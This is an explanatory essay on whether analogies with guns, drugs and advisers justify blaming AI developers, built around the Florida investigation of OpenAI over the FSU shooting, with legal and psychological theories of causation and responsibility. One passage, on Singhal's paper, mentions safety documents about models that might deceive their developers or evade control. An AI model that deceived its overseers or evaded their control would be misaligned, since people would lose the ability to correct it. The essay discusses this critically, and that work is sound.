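# Blaming AI developers by analogy: when comparisons with guns, drugs and other outside causes hold and when they fail

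## How an argument from analogy assigns blame

When someone comes to harm, or harms others, after using an artificial intelligence (AI) system, people often use comparisons to argue about whether the company behind it is to blame. Critics compare the company to a drug dealer or an accomplice, while defenders compare it to a library or a gun maker. Philosophers call this an argument from analogy. It takes the judgment people already have about a familiar case, the source case, and applies it to a disputed one, the target case. In disputes about AI, the target case involves a developer that builds the model, a deployer that offers it to the public, and a user. The developer and the deployer are often the same company.

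A shooting in Florida led to two rival analogies for an AI chatbot. In April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and injured five more. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI because the accused man had allegedly consulted the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, before the attack. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were "a person on the other end of that screen", his prosecutors would charge that person with murder. Kate Waters, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that ChatGPT is a "general-purpose tool" with hundreds of millions of law-abiding users. Both remarks appear in NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Uthmeier compared the chatbot to a person who gave advice, while Waters described it as a tool that anyone could misuse. They were talking about the same conversations,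 so their disagreement is only partly about facts. It is also about which source case fits, and settling that requires a standard of fit.

### What makes a comparison hold

Stripped of its subject, the argument looks like this:

- The source case has features F and deserves verdict V.
- The target case has features F.
- So the target case deserves verdict V.

Paul Bartha gives nearly the same form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* and stresses that the conclusion does not follow with certainty. The target may have another feature that changes the verdict, or F may be irrelevant to V.

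In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed laying out arguments from analogy in two columns, one for each case, with matching items side by side. Some rows show similarities and some show differences. Others list a feature of the source case that nobody has yet shown the target to have or lack. John Maynard Keynes had earlier named these three the positive, negative and neutral analogy. Uthmeier's comparison looks roughly like this.

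| | Source: a person who advises a killer | Target: ChatGPT and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Answers the killer's questions before the attack | Answered the accused man's questions before the attack, according to prosecutors |
| Difference | Is a human being, whom a court can try | Is software; a court can try only the company or its staff |
| Unknown | Understands what the killer is planning | In dispute |
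| Verdict | Guilty of murder | Criminal liability for OpenAI? |

The dispute in the third row is unresolved. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a civil suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the man planned.

Hesse also distinguished relations across the table, which link one case to the other, from relations down a column, which link features of the same case. Blame depends on the relations down the column. A person who advises a killer is guilty because he gives the advice while understanding the plan. Answering questions is not enough, since nobody would charge a receptionist for telling a caller when the lobby is busiest if the caller turned out to be a robber. Uthmeier's comparison therefore depends most on the row for understanding the plan, which is still marked unknown.

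Bartha turns this into a two-part test. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the verdict in the source case. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target case, which means that no difference between the cases breaks it. Similarities that are part of this connection are relevant, and the others add nothing to the argument, however many there are.

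That last claim goes against John Stuart Mill's view that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion a little more probable. Peter Achinstein, another philosopher of science, gave a deliberately absurd example to show how resemblance alone can mislead. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules: each thing bears the relation to itself, if A bears it to B then B bears it to A, and if A bears it to B and B to C then A bears it to C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be silly to expect congruent line segments to do so.

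With chatbots, it is harder to notice when a comparison relies on similarities that don't bear on blame. ChatGPT resembles a public library in that it covers almost every subject, answers strangers and helps students with their homework. None of these similarities explains why people excuse a librarian when a reader commits a crime with the help of a book. They excuse her because she would lend that book to anybody and does not know what this reader intends. The library comparison has force if ChatGPT shares those two features.

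A likeness can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but only because it is colder, and cold makes life less likely. The Florida case is similar. In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) quotes the complaint of Vandana Joshi, a victim's widow who is suing OpenAI. By Joshi's own account, ChatGPT advised the man to see a therapist and twice directed him to a suicide prevention hotline, which makes it more like a human confidant and less like an accomplice.

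### How lawyers distinguish a precedent

Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States have to make comparisons of this kind because they must follow earlier rulings in later cases of the same sort. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) a consumer fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the manufacturer liable because a maker owes consumers reasonable care when carelessness could foreseeably hurt them and they have no chance to examine the product first. In 1941 a court extended this principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. But in a 1932 case in which a defective crane injured a workman, the court refused to apply it, because the workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. Although a lift looks more like a crane than a bottle of ginger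 beer, the courts treated it like the ginger beer because the reason for the first decision applied to the lift and not to the crane.

In law, a court "distinguishes" a precedent when it declines to follow the earlier ruling because the facts differ. Grant Lamond's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out two limits on this practice. The later court must keep the factors on which the earlier ruling rested and add to them, and its narrower ruling must still give the same result in the earlier case. A judge therefore cannot distinguish a precedent by citing a fact that was also present in the earlier case, because that would amount to calling the earlier decision wrong.

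It is also hard to decide how broadly to describe the facts. The ginger beer was a beverage, but it was also a consumable, an article for human use and a thing that can injure people if its maker is careless. Each description covers more cases than the last, and the right one depends on the legal issue. Lamond gives the example of knives, which are like guns if the issue is weapons and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. "Tool" and "adviser" are likewise rival descriptions of ChatGPT, and asking which it really is doesn't help much until we say what the classification is for.

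An analogy isn't binding where precedent doesn't apply, so a listener who dislikes the verdict in the original case can refuse to extend it to the new one. English law once held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century lawyers increasingly found the rule objectionable, and no one proposed extending it to unmarried couples. Comparisons with the gun trade are open to the same reply. Someone who thinks gun makers should pay for shootings will hear "OpenAI is like a gun maker" as an argument for holding OpenAI liable.

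### Causation, blame and liability

An argument from analogy can apply a verdict about causation, blame or liability from one case to another, and people shift between these three verdicts. Causation concerns what produced the harm, blame concerns who deserves criticism for it, and liability concerns who must pay or face punishment.

Causing a harm, deserving blame for it and being liable for it often go together, but they need not. A shopkeeper who sells a hammer to a stranger may contribute to a killing without deserving any blame for it. A would-be murderer whose shot misses deserves a lot of blame and faces punishment, though he has caused no death. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner points out that an employer can be liable for wrongs that employees commit even if the employer did nothing to cause them. Lawyers say that the employer "bears the risk" of what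 someone else does.

This separation matters for Uthmeier's argument. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). The legal basis is aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping another person to commit a wrong. Florida can treat anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who carries it out. Even if Uthmeier is right about all of that, his argument establishes only the guilt of a hypothetical person. According to FOX 13 News, he conceded that ChatGPT is not a person and added that there is nothing new about holding corporations criminally liable. That is true, but the comparison with a human adviser does not show that OpenAI is liable, because ChatGPT is the adviser in it and OpenAI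 is closer to the adviser's employer, or to whoever trained him. Blaming the company requires a second argument, about what people at OpenAI knew, designed or neglected, and Uthmeier told reporters that his office would look into that.

Shavell (1996), in *Causation and Tort Liability*, defines an act as a *but-for cause* of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without the act. Far too many things pass this test. Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, observes that the oxygen over England and the timber in Scotland were probably both necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. People treat most such factors as background, or *enabling conditions*, and single out one as the *decisive cause* that explains the harm. Theories differ on how people choose that cause.

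The law narrows the set of but-for causes with *proximate cause*, the test of whether such a cause is closely enough linked to the harm to ground liability. Moore finds no precise definition of it, only maxims that the cause must not be remote, the causal route must not be freakish, and the harm must not be a coincidence. An *intervening act* comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm, and lawyers call it superseding when it relieves the defendant of liability. In Gardner's example, a burglary brings a police officer to the house, and the officer steals the owner's wallet. Without the burglary the wallet would still be there, but a court would probably hold only the officer responsible for its loss. Harm is *foreseeable* if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of that kind.

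*Negligence* is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, causing harm to someone the defendant owed that care. A *product defect* is a fault in a product's design, manufacture or warnings for which its maker can be liable. A defect depends on the product rather than the maker's conduct, so a company can be liable for a badly assembled product even if nobody on the assembly line was careless.

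### Seven questions

Seven questions cover the features that produce blame in the familiar source cases. A comparison holds on a question when the source case and the target case have the same answer. Adding up the answers would repeat the mistake about the swans, because the verdict in each source case depends much more on some questions than on others, and the answer to one question can change how much another matters.

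1. Would the harm have happened anyway? People blame those who bring about bad results more than those who merely try to, and bringing about a result seems to require making a difference to it. Brown leans heavily on this point. She argues that the accused man could have found everything ChatGPT told him with a basic internet search, and that a motivated criminal does not give up because a chatbot refuses to answer. But there are two claims here, that he could have obtained the information elsewhere and that he did not need it, and only the second takes ChatGPT out of the causal story. Suppose that one fire burns down a house just before another would have done so. The law holds the person who lit the first fire liable, although the house was doomed. In the same way, a supplier who in fact supplied the means cannot clear himself just by naming other suppliers. Lawyers do not all agree about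 helpers, though: H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote the standard work on legal causation, hesitated to call a gun seller's help straightforwardly causal. The question gets harder still when the complaint concerns a missing safeguard. In an American case about a drowned crewman and an absent life preserver, the difficulty was whether anybody would have thrown it in time.

2. Did a free and informed act come between? Someone who chooses to do harm, knowing what he is doing, has the first claim on the blame. Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists what the law demands before such an act breaks the chain back to the defendant. The person must have acted voluntarily, under no coercion, with a sound mind and with serious fault, usually intention. He must also have acted from a motive that the defendant did not supply. The last condition matters a great deal for chatbots.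 In Gardner's terms, we bear more of the risk for what we give others a reason to do than for what we merely give them an opportunity to do. Selling a man a gun gives him an opportunity, whereas feeding his hatred comes closer to giving him a reason.

3. What did the maker know or foresee? A company cannot fairly take the blame for failing to guard against something it had no way to expect. The two sides in Florida answer this question at different levels. OpenAI denies that it could have known what one particular man was planning. Uthmeier, as NPR quotes him, asks whether people at the company knew that "this type of dangerous behavior might take place". Any firm with hundreds of millions of users can expect that some of them will be violent, and so can any firm that makes kitchen knives. General knowledge of that sort supports a duty to build in reasonable precautions. It is a poor basis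 for calling anyone an accomplice, because an accomplice knows about the crime he is helping with.

4. Was the help general, or fitted to this person's plan? Help that goes out to everybody in the same form mostly serves innocent people, and a maker who withholds it makes them pay for the conduct of a few. Help shaped around one person's scheme has little use except to the scheme, and the act of shaping it is evidence that the helper understood. This is the substance behind a quarrel over words: Joshi calls what ChatGPT produced "advice", while Brown calls it "neutral information" of a kind that hunters, researchers and worried students also ask for. Answers can be neutral one at a time and still amount to tailored help when someone puts them together, so it matters whether the questions came in a single conversation or in scattered ones. Brown notes that the fact that the man asked all of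 them does not show that he asked them together.

5. Did the maker keep control after the sale? Once a gun has left the shop, its manufacturer can do nothing about who fires it. Most chatbots run on the developer's or deployer's own computers, so the company can monitor conversations, alter the model and close accounts. (A model that anyone can download and run is the exception, and its developer's position is nearer to the gun maker's.) Control bears on blame in two ways. The law sometimes makes people answer for an animal or machine in their charge, whatever they themselves did. And although the law seldom punishes a mere failure to prevent harm, it makes exceptions for those who have a special status, who have undertaken to help or who created the danger; a company that runs the conversation has a harder time presenting itself as a bystander. How it ought to use its control is another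 matter. Brown warns that if AI companies report every worrying chat, the police will drown in useless tips and innocent users will pay for it.

6. Does the thing change the user's judgement or will? If it does, the free and informed act of the second question may not have been free or informed. Gardner describes the extreme case in criminal law. Someone who hypnotises another person, drugs him to make him aggressive or deceives him about what he is doing has turned him into an "innocent agent", and the law treats the manipulator as having done the deed directly. Guns do not work on the mind in this way, but some drugs do. Whether chatbots can do it to some users is at the heart of several suits: NPR mentions one in which a family accuses Google's Gemini chatbot of pushing a man towards violence before his suicide. Google replies that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm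 and that the chatbot referred him to a crisis hotline many times. A user's existing fragility does not automatically help the defendant, because under an old common-law maxim a wrongdoer must take his victim as he finds him.

7. Did it fail, or work as designed? People get hurt by products that function perfectly. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, gives the example of a driver who ploughed into a bicycle shop in a car with no sign of a fault. A gun that fires where its owner points it has worked; one that explodes in his hand has not, and few people would hesitate to blame the maker for that. With chatbots the line is less clear. A manufacturing defect, as the Congressional Research Service (2014) defines it, is a departure from the manufacturer's own design specifications, and a developer has no specification that lists the right reply to every message.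 Joshi pleads the point both ways: either ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" between the man's questions, or OpenAI never properly designed it to recognise the threat. If the second is right, ChatGPT may have worked just as OpenAI built it, and she has to show that OpenAI should have built it differently.

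## "Guns don't kill people": telling a cause from an enabling condition

OpenAI defends ChatGPT as a general tool that nearly everybody uses lawfully. This defence resembles a slogan from the American gun debate, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", which dates back at least to the 1910s and which the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, helped make famous. The slogan is literally true, but it doesn't rebut anyone's view, because nobody thinks that a gun shoots people by itself.

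A 2015 post from Philosophy Talk, a radio programme about philosophy, points out that supporters of gun control need only the modest claim that the killer could not have killed so many people without a gun. In June of that year a man shot nine people dead in a church in Charleston, South Carolina. He might have killed only one with a knife. If so, the gun was a but-for cause of most of those deaths, which the slogan doesn't contradict.

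So people who use the slogan presumably mean instead that the shooter is the decisive cause and the gun only an enabling condition. They usually then infer that we should leave guns and gun makers alone. "The AI didn't do it" relies on the same two steps. The first step needs an account of what separates a cause from an enabling condition, and the second needs a reason to think that enabling a harm is innocent.

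### Why the spark and not the oxygen

A fire needs a spark, fuel and oxygen, yet people call the spark the cause and hardly think of the oxygen. *Causes versus enabling conditions* (Cheng and Novick, 1991) gives the example of a plane crash. Investigators will blame a broken part or a pilot's mistake but not gravity, although the plane could not have crashed without it.

John Stuart Mill thought we have no good reason to single out one condition as the cause, and he called the way we do it "capricious". Each condition is necessary and all of them together are sufficient, so each stands in the same relation to the effect. Much philosophy of causation still treats the conditions as equals. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, illustrate this "egalitarian" idea with an email. The electricity flowing to the laptop caused the email just as much as the writer's pressing "send"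 did. If that is all there is to say, nobody can defend or refute the slogan. It would show which condition the speaker cares about, and "guns kill people" would be just as good.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie refined the analysis of what causes a kind of event, such as forest fires. Forest fires in general do not need lightning, because a cigarette will also start one if the wood is dry. Killings in general do not need guns either, but a particular victim might still have survived if the killer had not had a gun.

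The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré replied to Mill that the choice of a cause is sensible and follows a pattern. People pick abnormal events over normal ones, and free, deliberate human acts over everything else. What counts as normal depends on the setting. If a fire starts in a laboratory that takes care to keep oxygen out, it is natural to say that oxygen caused it.

In the same way, a gun can be a background condition in one setting and a cause in another. In a town where most households own one, people would treat the gun as background and the shooting as the cause. In a prison, where guards search everyone for weapons, a gun is as abnormal as oxygen in that laboratory, and after a shooting people would ask who let it in. Hart and Honoré's other contrast applies in both settings, because the prisoner who fired the gun also chose to fire it. This contrast is the better argument for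 the slogan. It explains why we blame the shooter first, though it doesn't show that we should blame nobody else.

Mackie suggested that asking what caused an event means asking what made the difference between the occasion when it happened and the occasions when it didn't. Suppose Jones strikes a match to light his cigarette and his block of flats explodes because of a gas leak. People light cigarettes there every day without an explosion, so the leak is the cause. For the same reason, we don't call a man's birth the cause of his death.

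Some psychologists offered a simpler explanation: people call something a cause when the person asking does not already know about it. An adult who asks about a fire knows about oxygen, so we don't mention it. Cheng and Novick tested this on 76 students, who read about Joan, a woman whose garden was thriving while some of her neighbours' plants were brown and shrivelled. In one version Joan's mother asked her why her plants grew so well, and in the other an alien who knew very little about plants asked. When the students answered in their own words, 26% mentioned sunlight in the alien version, compared with 5% in the mother version. But when they were asked to sort a list of factors into causes and mere conditions, the listener made almost no difference. In the alien version 18% called sunlight a cause, compared with 21% in the mother version, and 90% in each version called watering a cause.

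Which factors we mention therefore depends on who is asking, but we seem to regard a factor as the cause when it varies between the cases we are comparing. The students all knew that plants need both water and sunlight, but the sun shone on every garden in the street, while only some of the neighbours watered.

### Two towns

Cheng and Novick turned this into a formula, which they call the probabilistic contrast:

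ΔP = P(effect, given the factor) − P(effect, without the factor)

To tell a cause from an enabling condition, we look at the "focal set", the cases implicitly compared in the question. Within that set, we subtract the effect's frequency without the factor from its frequency with the factor. If the effect is noticeably more common with the factor, the factor is a cause. If every case has the factor, we can't calculate the difference. The factor is then an enabling condition if it makes a difference in some other set of cases, and irrelevant if it makes none in any set. For a forest fire, lightning is a cause, oxygen is an enabling condition and the stones on the ground are irrelevant.

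In a second experiment 78 students read two stories about plants. In one, a farmer's corn ripened in fields with rich soil and failed in fields with exhausted soil, while all the fields got the same sun and water. In the other, dandelions grew in the open parts of a yard and not under the trees, while the soil and water were the same throughout. About 90% called nutrients a cause of the corn's growth, but only 7% called them a cause of the dandelions' growth. For sunlight the figures were 12% for the corn and 93% for the dandelions. Cheng and Novick also varied whether rich soil and sunny ground were common or rare in the area, and this had no discernible effect. (These percentages leave out the 11% to 17% of students who had compared the cases differently from the way the experimenters intended. Including them weakens the result a little.)

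The same arithmetic works for guns. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Adults who intend to kill | Of these, kill someone | Other adults | Of these, kill someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, where every adult owns a gun | 100 | 40 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Town B, where no adult owns a gun | 100 | 10 | 9,900 | 0 |

Suppose somebody asks why 40 people in Town A killed when their neighbours did not. The focal set is Town A, where every adult has a gun, so there is no contrast for guns. The contrast for intent is 40/100 − 0/9,900, or 0.40. Intent is the cause and the gun is an enabling condition, so "people kill people" is the right answer.

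Now suppose somebody asks why people who want to kill succeed much more often in Town A than in Town B. The focal set is the 200 people across the two towns who intend to kill. They all have the intent but gun ownership varies, so the contrast for guns is 40/100 − 10/100, or 0.30. This time guns are the cause and intent is the enabling condition.

But the size of a contrast is not a good measure of how much a factor matters. If we count all 20,000 adults, the contrast for guns shrinks to 0.004 − 0.001, or 0.003, because hardly anybody wants to kill, even though Town A still has 30 more killers.

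The slogan and its opposite are answers to different questions. At a murder trial we want to know why this man fired when other gun owners did not, and "people kill people" is a good reply. That reply is a bad one in a debate about gun laws, where we want to know what would happen if fewer people had guns, because it compares only people who are already armed. The reverse mistake, which is just as easy to make, is to excuse a murderer by citing the rate of gun ownership. The numbers for towns A and B are invented, so it would take research to find out whether real towns are anything like them.

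Whether "the AI didn't do it" is true also depends on which cases we compare. OpenAI's reply suggests a comparison with the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. Almost none of them shoot anyone, so whatever set the gunman in Florida apart was something about him. But we could also look only at people who plan violence, and compare those whose chatbot answers their questions with those whose chatbot refuses or who have none. In that set the chatbot varies, so it could be a cause. Elizabeth Nolan Brown argues that the accused man could have found everything with a basic internet search, which implies that violence would be nearly as common without the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot makes no difference in any set of cases, it was not even an enabling condition, and was as irrelevant as the stones in the forest. People who say that the AI didn't do it may mean that it was only an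 enabling condition or that it was not even that, and the second claim needs much more evidence.

The natural way to judge a developer is to compare cases in which its own decisions differ. OpenAI can choose how ChatGPT replies to users, though not what they want. A defence that looks only at people using the same chatbot takes the chatbot's behaviour as given, when that behaviour is what the company is accused of getting wrong. A large difference in outcomes between the developer's options would not be enough to establish blame, which also depends on what the company knew, but it would be a reason to consider it.

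The plant example has two limits. First, Cheng and Novick say they are studying causation rather than responsibility, so they leave aside Hart and Honoré's point about free human acts, which the slogan depends on most. Second, a contrast describes a set of cases, so even if guns quadruple the number of killings, we can't infer from that whether a particular victim would be alive without them.

### Broken rules and broken tools

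The contrast is hard to apply to a story that the experimental philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser used in a 2008 study. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both regularly do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Both acts were necessary for the problem and both were common, so the contrast cannot distinguish them. Yet people in the study tended to say that the professor caused the problem. McHugh (2024), in *Causal selection and causal decision theory*, compares this story with a version in which the department allows everybody to take pens, so the professor breaks no rule.

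Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, explain such results by the alternatives that come to mind. When we look for a cause, we imagine things going differently, and what we imagine is guided by norms, which include both what usually happens and what ought to happen. We can easily picture the professor obeying the rule, but it is harder to see why the assistant should have done anything else.

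This doesn't quite contradict Cheng and Novick. They found that it made no difference whether a factor was common or rare, but nobody in their stories broke a rule. Perhaps people first look for what varies and then, among those things, for what went wrong. The question is still open. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, also argue that people find causes by imagining how things could have gone differently. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, have since compared models of how people do this by asking them both to imagine such alternatives and to pick causes.

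Philosophy Talk uses Hitchcock and Knobe's theory to explain why the slogan is effective. If the cause is whatever departs most from normal, then naming the shooter as the cause implies, without argument, that owning the gun was normal. The post recommends replying that people *with guns* kill people, and that we shouldn't treat carrying a gun as normal. That reply makes the hidden assumption explicit, though it proves nothing about guns. Chatbots are so new that people haven't yet agreed on what is normal for them. Brown's description of ChatGPT's answers as "neutral information" implies that it is normal for a chatbot to answer questions like the accused man's, but the victim's widow, who is suing OpenAI, disagrees.

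Earlier studies found that when someone does wrong with a tool, people see the person as more of a cause but don't see the tool that way. In *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, the psychologists Jonathan Kominsky and Jonathan Phillips argue that tools have their own norms, about how they are supposed to work. When a tool malfunctions, people see it as more of a cause, much as they do a person who does wrong.

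This may be why the slogan sounds better for guns than for chatbots. The gun in a murder has seldom malfunctioned, but if a company says that its chatbot will refuse to help with violence and the chatbot helps anyway, it looks like a tool that has broken. A developer who denies that anything malfunctioned then has to say that the chatbot was meant to give those answers, which is not a comfortable thing to say either. (Whether people see a chatbot as a tool at all, or as something closer to a person, is a matter for experiments on AI itself.)

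### Is an enabler a kind of cause?

In *Causes, enablers, and the law*, Frosch, Cowley and Johnson-Laird think that all these theories overlook the simple fact that "cause" and "enable" differ in meaning. In their example, Mary throws a lighted cigarette into a bush. Just as the cigarette is going out, Laura deliberately throws petrol on it, and the fire burns down a neighbour's house.

Once Mary's cigarette is in the bush, there is a fire if Laura throws the petrol. If she doesn't, there is no fire unless one starts for some other reason. Without the cigarette there is no fire whether Laura throws the petrol or not. So Mary enables the fire, meaning that her act is necessary for it, and Laura causes it, meaning that her act is sufficient once Mary has acted. A shooting fits this pattern. Without a gun nobody gets shot, however much the man wants to shoot, and with a loaded gun in his hand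 he only has to aim and pull the trigger. On this view, the gun enabled the death and the man caused it.

Frosch and colleagues ran three experiments with 86 students in all. The students read six stories of this kind and rated one or both of the characters on five-point scales for how far the person caused rather than enabled the outcome, how responsible they were, how long a prison sentence they should get and how much they should pay in damages. The students rated the causers higher than the enablers on all four scales in every experiment, even the third, where each story mentioned only one of the two people.

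The result is clear, but the reason for it is less clear. Laura acts deliberately, while Mary seems careless. In another story, a contractor leaves a lift shaft open, and a second man, who knows the lift isn't there, invites somebody to step inside. The causers in these stories mean harm or at least know about the danger, and the students may have been punishing them for that rather than for their causal role. Separating the two explanations would require stories with a malicious enabler and a clumsy causer.

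The enablers still got some of the blame. The students rated the causers more harshly in the third experiment, where the causers appeared alone, than in the first two. Frosch and colleagues suggest that when both people are present, the enabler takes on some of the responsibility that would otherwise fall on the causer. Mary, the enabler, had thrown a lighted cigarette into a bush. So even if the slogan is right about the word "cause", the students' ratings are evidence against the second step, from "only an enabler" to "not to blame".

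### Degrees of responsibility

If enablers bear some responsibility, it would be useful to know how much. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on this act. Anything that is not a cause of the outcome gets 0.

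Suppose eleven people vote and Mr B beats Mr G by 6 to 5. If any one of the six had switched, Mr B would have lost, so N is 0 and each of them has degree 1. If Mr B wins 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before one more switch could change the result, so N is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. The degrees do not have to add up to 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure matches, at least roughly, how people share out responsibility.

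In a shooting where the killer had no other weapon, the victim would have lived without the killer's decision or without the gun, so N is 0 and the degree is 1 for both. The measure therefore gives no support for ranking the shooter above the gun. It depends on how many substitutes there were and ignores the difference between a person who wants to kill and an object. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately leave out people's intentions and what else they could have done, both of which seem necessary for moral judgments.

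It does help with the argument that someone else would have supplied the same thing. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. The bottle would have broken without her, so on a simple but-for test she is not a cause, which is absurd. Chockler and Halpern get a better answer, but it depends on how much detail we include. If we record only who threw, Suzy and Billy are both causes with degree 1/2. If we also record whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy has degree 1 and Billy has 0. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, thinks this is an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause, in court or elsewhere, are often disagreeing about which description of events is better.

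Suppose a man gets information from a chatbot but would have looked it up on a search engine if the chatbot had refused. Across all such men, the contrast for chatbots may be zero. But if we record where this man actually got the information, the chatbot was a cause of his having it, with degree 1. Brown's point about internet searches is a good argument about whether refusals would prevent crimes, but a weaker one about what happened in a particular case.

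Chockler and Halpern separately define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility he should expect to have, given what he knows. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live bullets. The man who has them has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. They add that for legal purposes we might want to use what the person *should* have known instead.

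A developer is in a similar position when it decides which questions its chatbot will answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in a million answers of a certain kind goes to a man who will kill someone and could not do so without that answer. The developer can't tell which answer that is, so its degree of blame for any single answer is a millionth. But if it gives 100 million such answers, it should expect 100 deaths. Because it decides on all of them at once, it can hardly defend the decision by saying that each answer was unlikely to matter. If the developer also has a warning about a particular user, the odds change for that user's conversations, and its degree of blame changes with them.

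### Responsible without being a cause

All of this assumes that we can be responsible only for what we cause. Sartorio (2004) argues in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* that this is a mistake. In the paper's example, a dangerous chemical is leaking in a room at a plant, and the room will explode unless two workers in separate rooms each press a button at the same moment. The workers cannot talk to each other. Both know what they are supposed to do, but both decide to keep reading their magazines, and the room explodes.

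Either worker can truthfully say that pressing his button would have changed nothing, because the other did not press his. To test whether this means he didn't cause the explosion, Sartorio changes the story so that a machine is supposed to press the second button, and it jams. She thinks the first worker's failure to press his button clearly did not cause the explosion in this version. If it did, a man who stayed on the beach would cause a child to drown even when sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. Whether a person or a machine failed to press the other button cannot change what the worker causes, so he did not cause the explosion in the original story either. But he and his colleague are surely both responsible for it in that story, because otherwise two people who both did wrong would excuse each other.

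Sartorio replaces the old principle with a looser one: we are responsible for an outcome only if we are responsible for something that caused it. The workers' joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and each of them is responsible for that failure.

Someone who accepts Chockler and Halpern's definition will say that each worker's failure to press his button was a cause. If one of them had pressed his button, the other's failure would have been decisive, so N is 1 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But the same calculation gives 1/2 when the machine jams, and in that case the worker seems to be responsible only for not trying. So deciding which side is right about causation does not settle who is responsible.

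The argument applies to AI because safety often depends on several organisations. Suppose a chatbot company fails to report a user's threats, the user kills someone, and the police would have ignored the report anyway. The company and the police can each say that doing their own job would not have saved anyone. On Sartorio's view neither excuse works, because the joint failure was a human one. If instead a power cut would have blocked the report, the company would still deserve criticism for not sending it, but it could much more plausibly deny responsibility for the death.

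### Person and gun together

The French sociologist Bruno Latour rejected both "guns kill people" and "people kill people". He called the first view materialist and the second sociological, and thought each leaves out either the person's or the gun's part in the act. "You are different with a gun in your hand," he wrote, and the gun is also different when someone holds it.

Part of Latour's argument fits Cheng and Novick's arithmetic, which has a second formula for causes that work only in combination. We take the difference guns make among people who intend to kill and subtract the difference they make among everyone else. For the two towns, that is (0.40 − 0.10) − (0 − 0), or 0.30, so the cause is the combination of intent and gun. But Latour also claims that holding a gun changes what a person wants. If it does, Town A may have more than 100 would-be killers *because* it has guns, and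 we can't compare the towns as if intent were the same in both. Whether guns change intent is uncertain, and so is the matching claim about chatbots in the lawsuits.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, November 2026) applies Latour to AI models. It criticizes how companies and lawmakers describe danger. Singhal argues that when their safety documents discuss models that might evade control or deceive their developers, they treat the model as the gun that kills. When something goes wrong, people say that the model "went rogue". Singhal replies that a model's judgment comes from the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers, drew up its principles and set the limits for its tests. He borrows Latour's example of a speed bump, which keeps slowing cars long after the engineer who put it there has gone home.

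Saying "the AI went rogue" reverses the gun slogan by blaming the object instead of the people behind it. A company could use either argument, blaming the user when someone commits a crime with its model and the model when it does something alarming unprompted. Singhal replies to both that people and things act as a group, but only the people and institutions in the group can answer for what happens. How much each must answer for depends on what they knew, what authority they had and whether they could have intervened.

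Those last three tests mostly determine who is to blame, and they draw little on Latour. Millions of people wrote the text used to train ChatGPT. They are part of Latour's group, but nobody would blame them, because they knew nothing about any shooting and could not have stopped one. A developer knows far more and can change the model. A user who plans a murder knows the most about it, but Singhal writes about models that escape control and says little about such a user.

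Singhal also proposes that a developer that keeps its methods secret should have to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm. Normally the injured person has to prove that the product made a difference, which is hard when only the company knows how it built the model. But it may be just as hard for a company to prove that a conversation had no effect on a man who later killed someone, and if it failed, it would be held responsible for harms that its chatbot had nothing to do with.

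## Gun makers in court

People can sue gun makers, though those who compare AI developers with gun makers sometimes say that nobody can. Since 2005 a federal statute has blocked most American suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. But the statute has exceptions, and Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a gun-control group's manual for plaintiffs, says that plaintiffs "can and do win".

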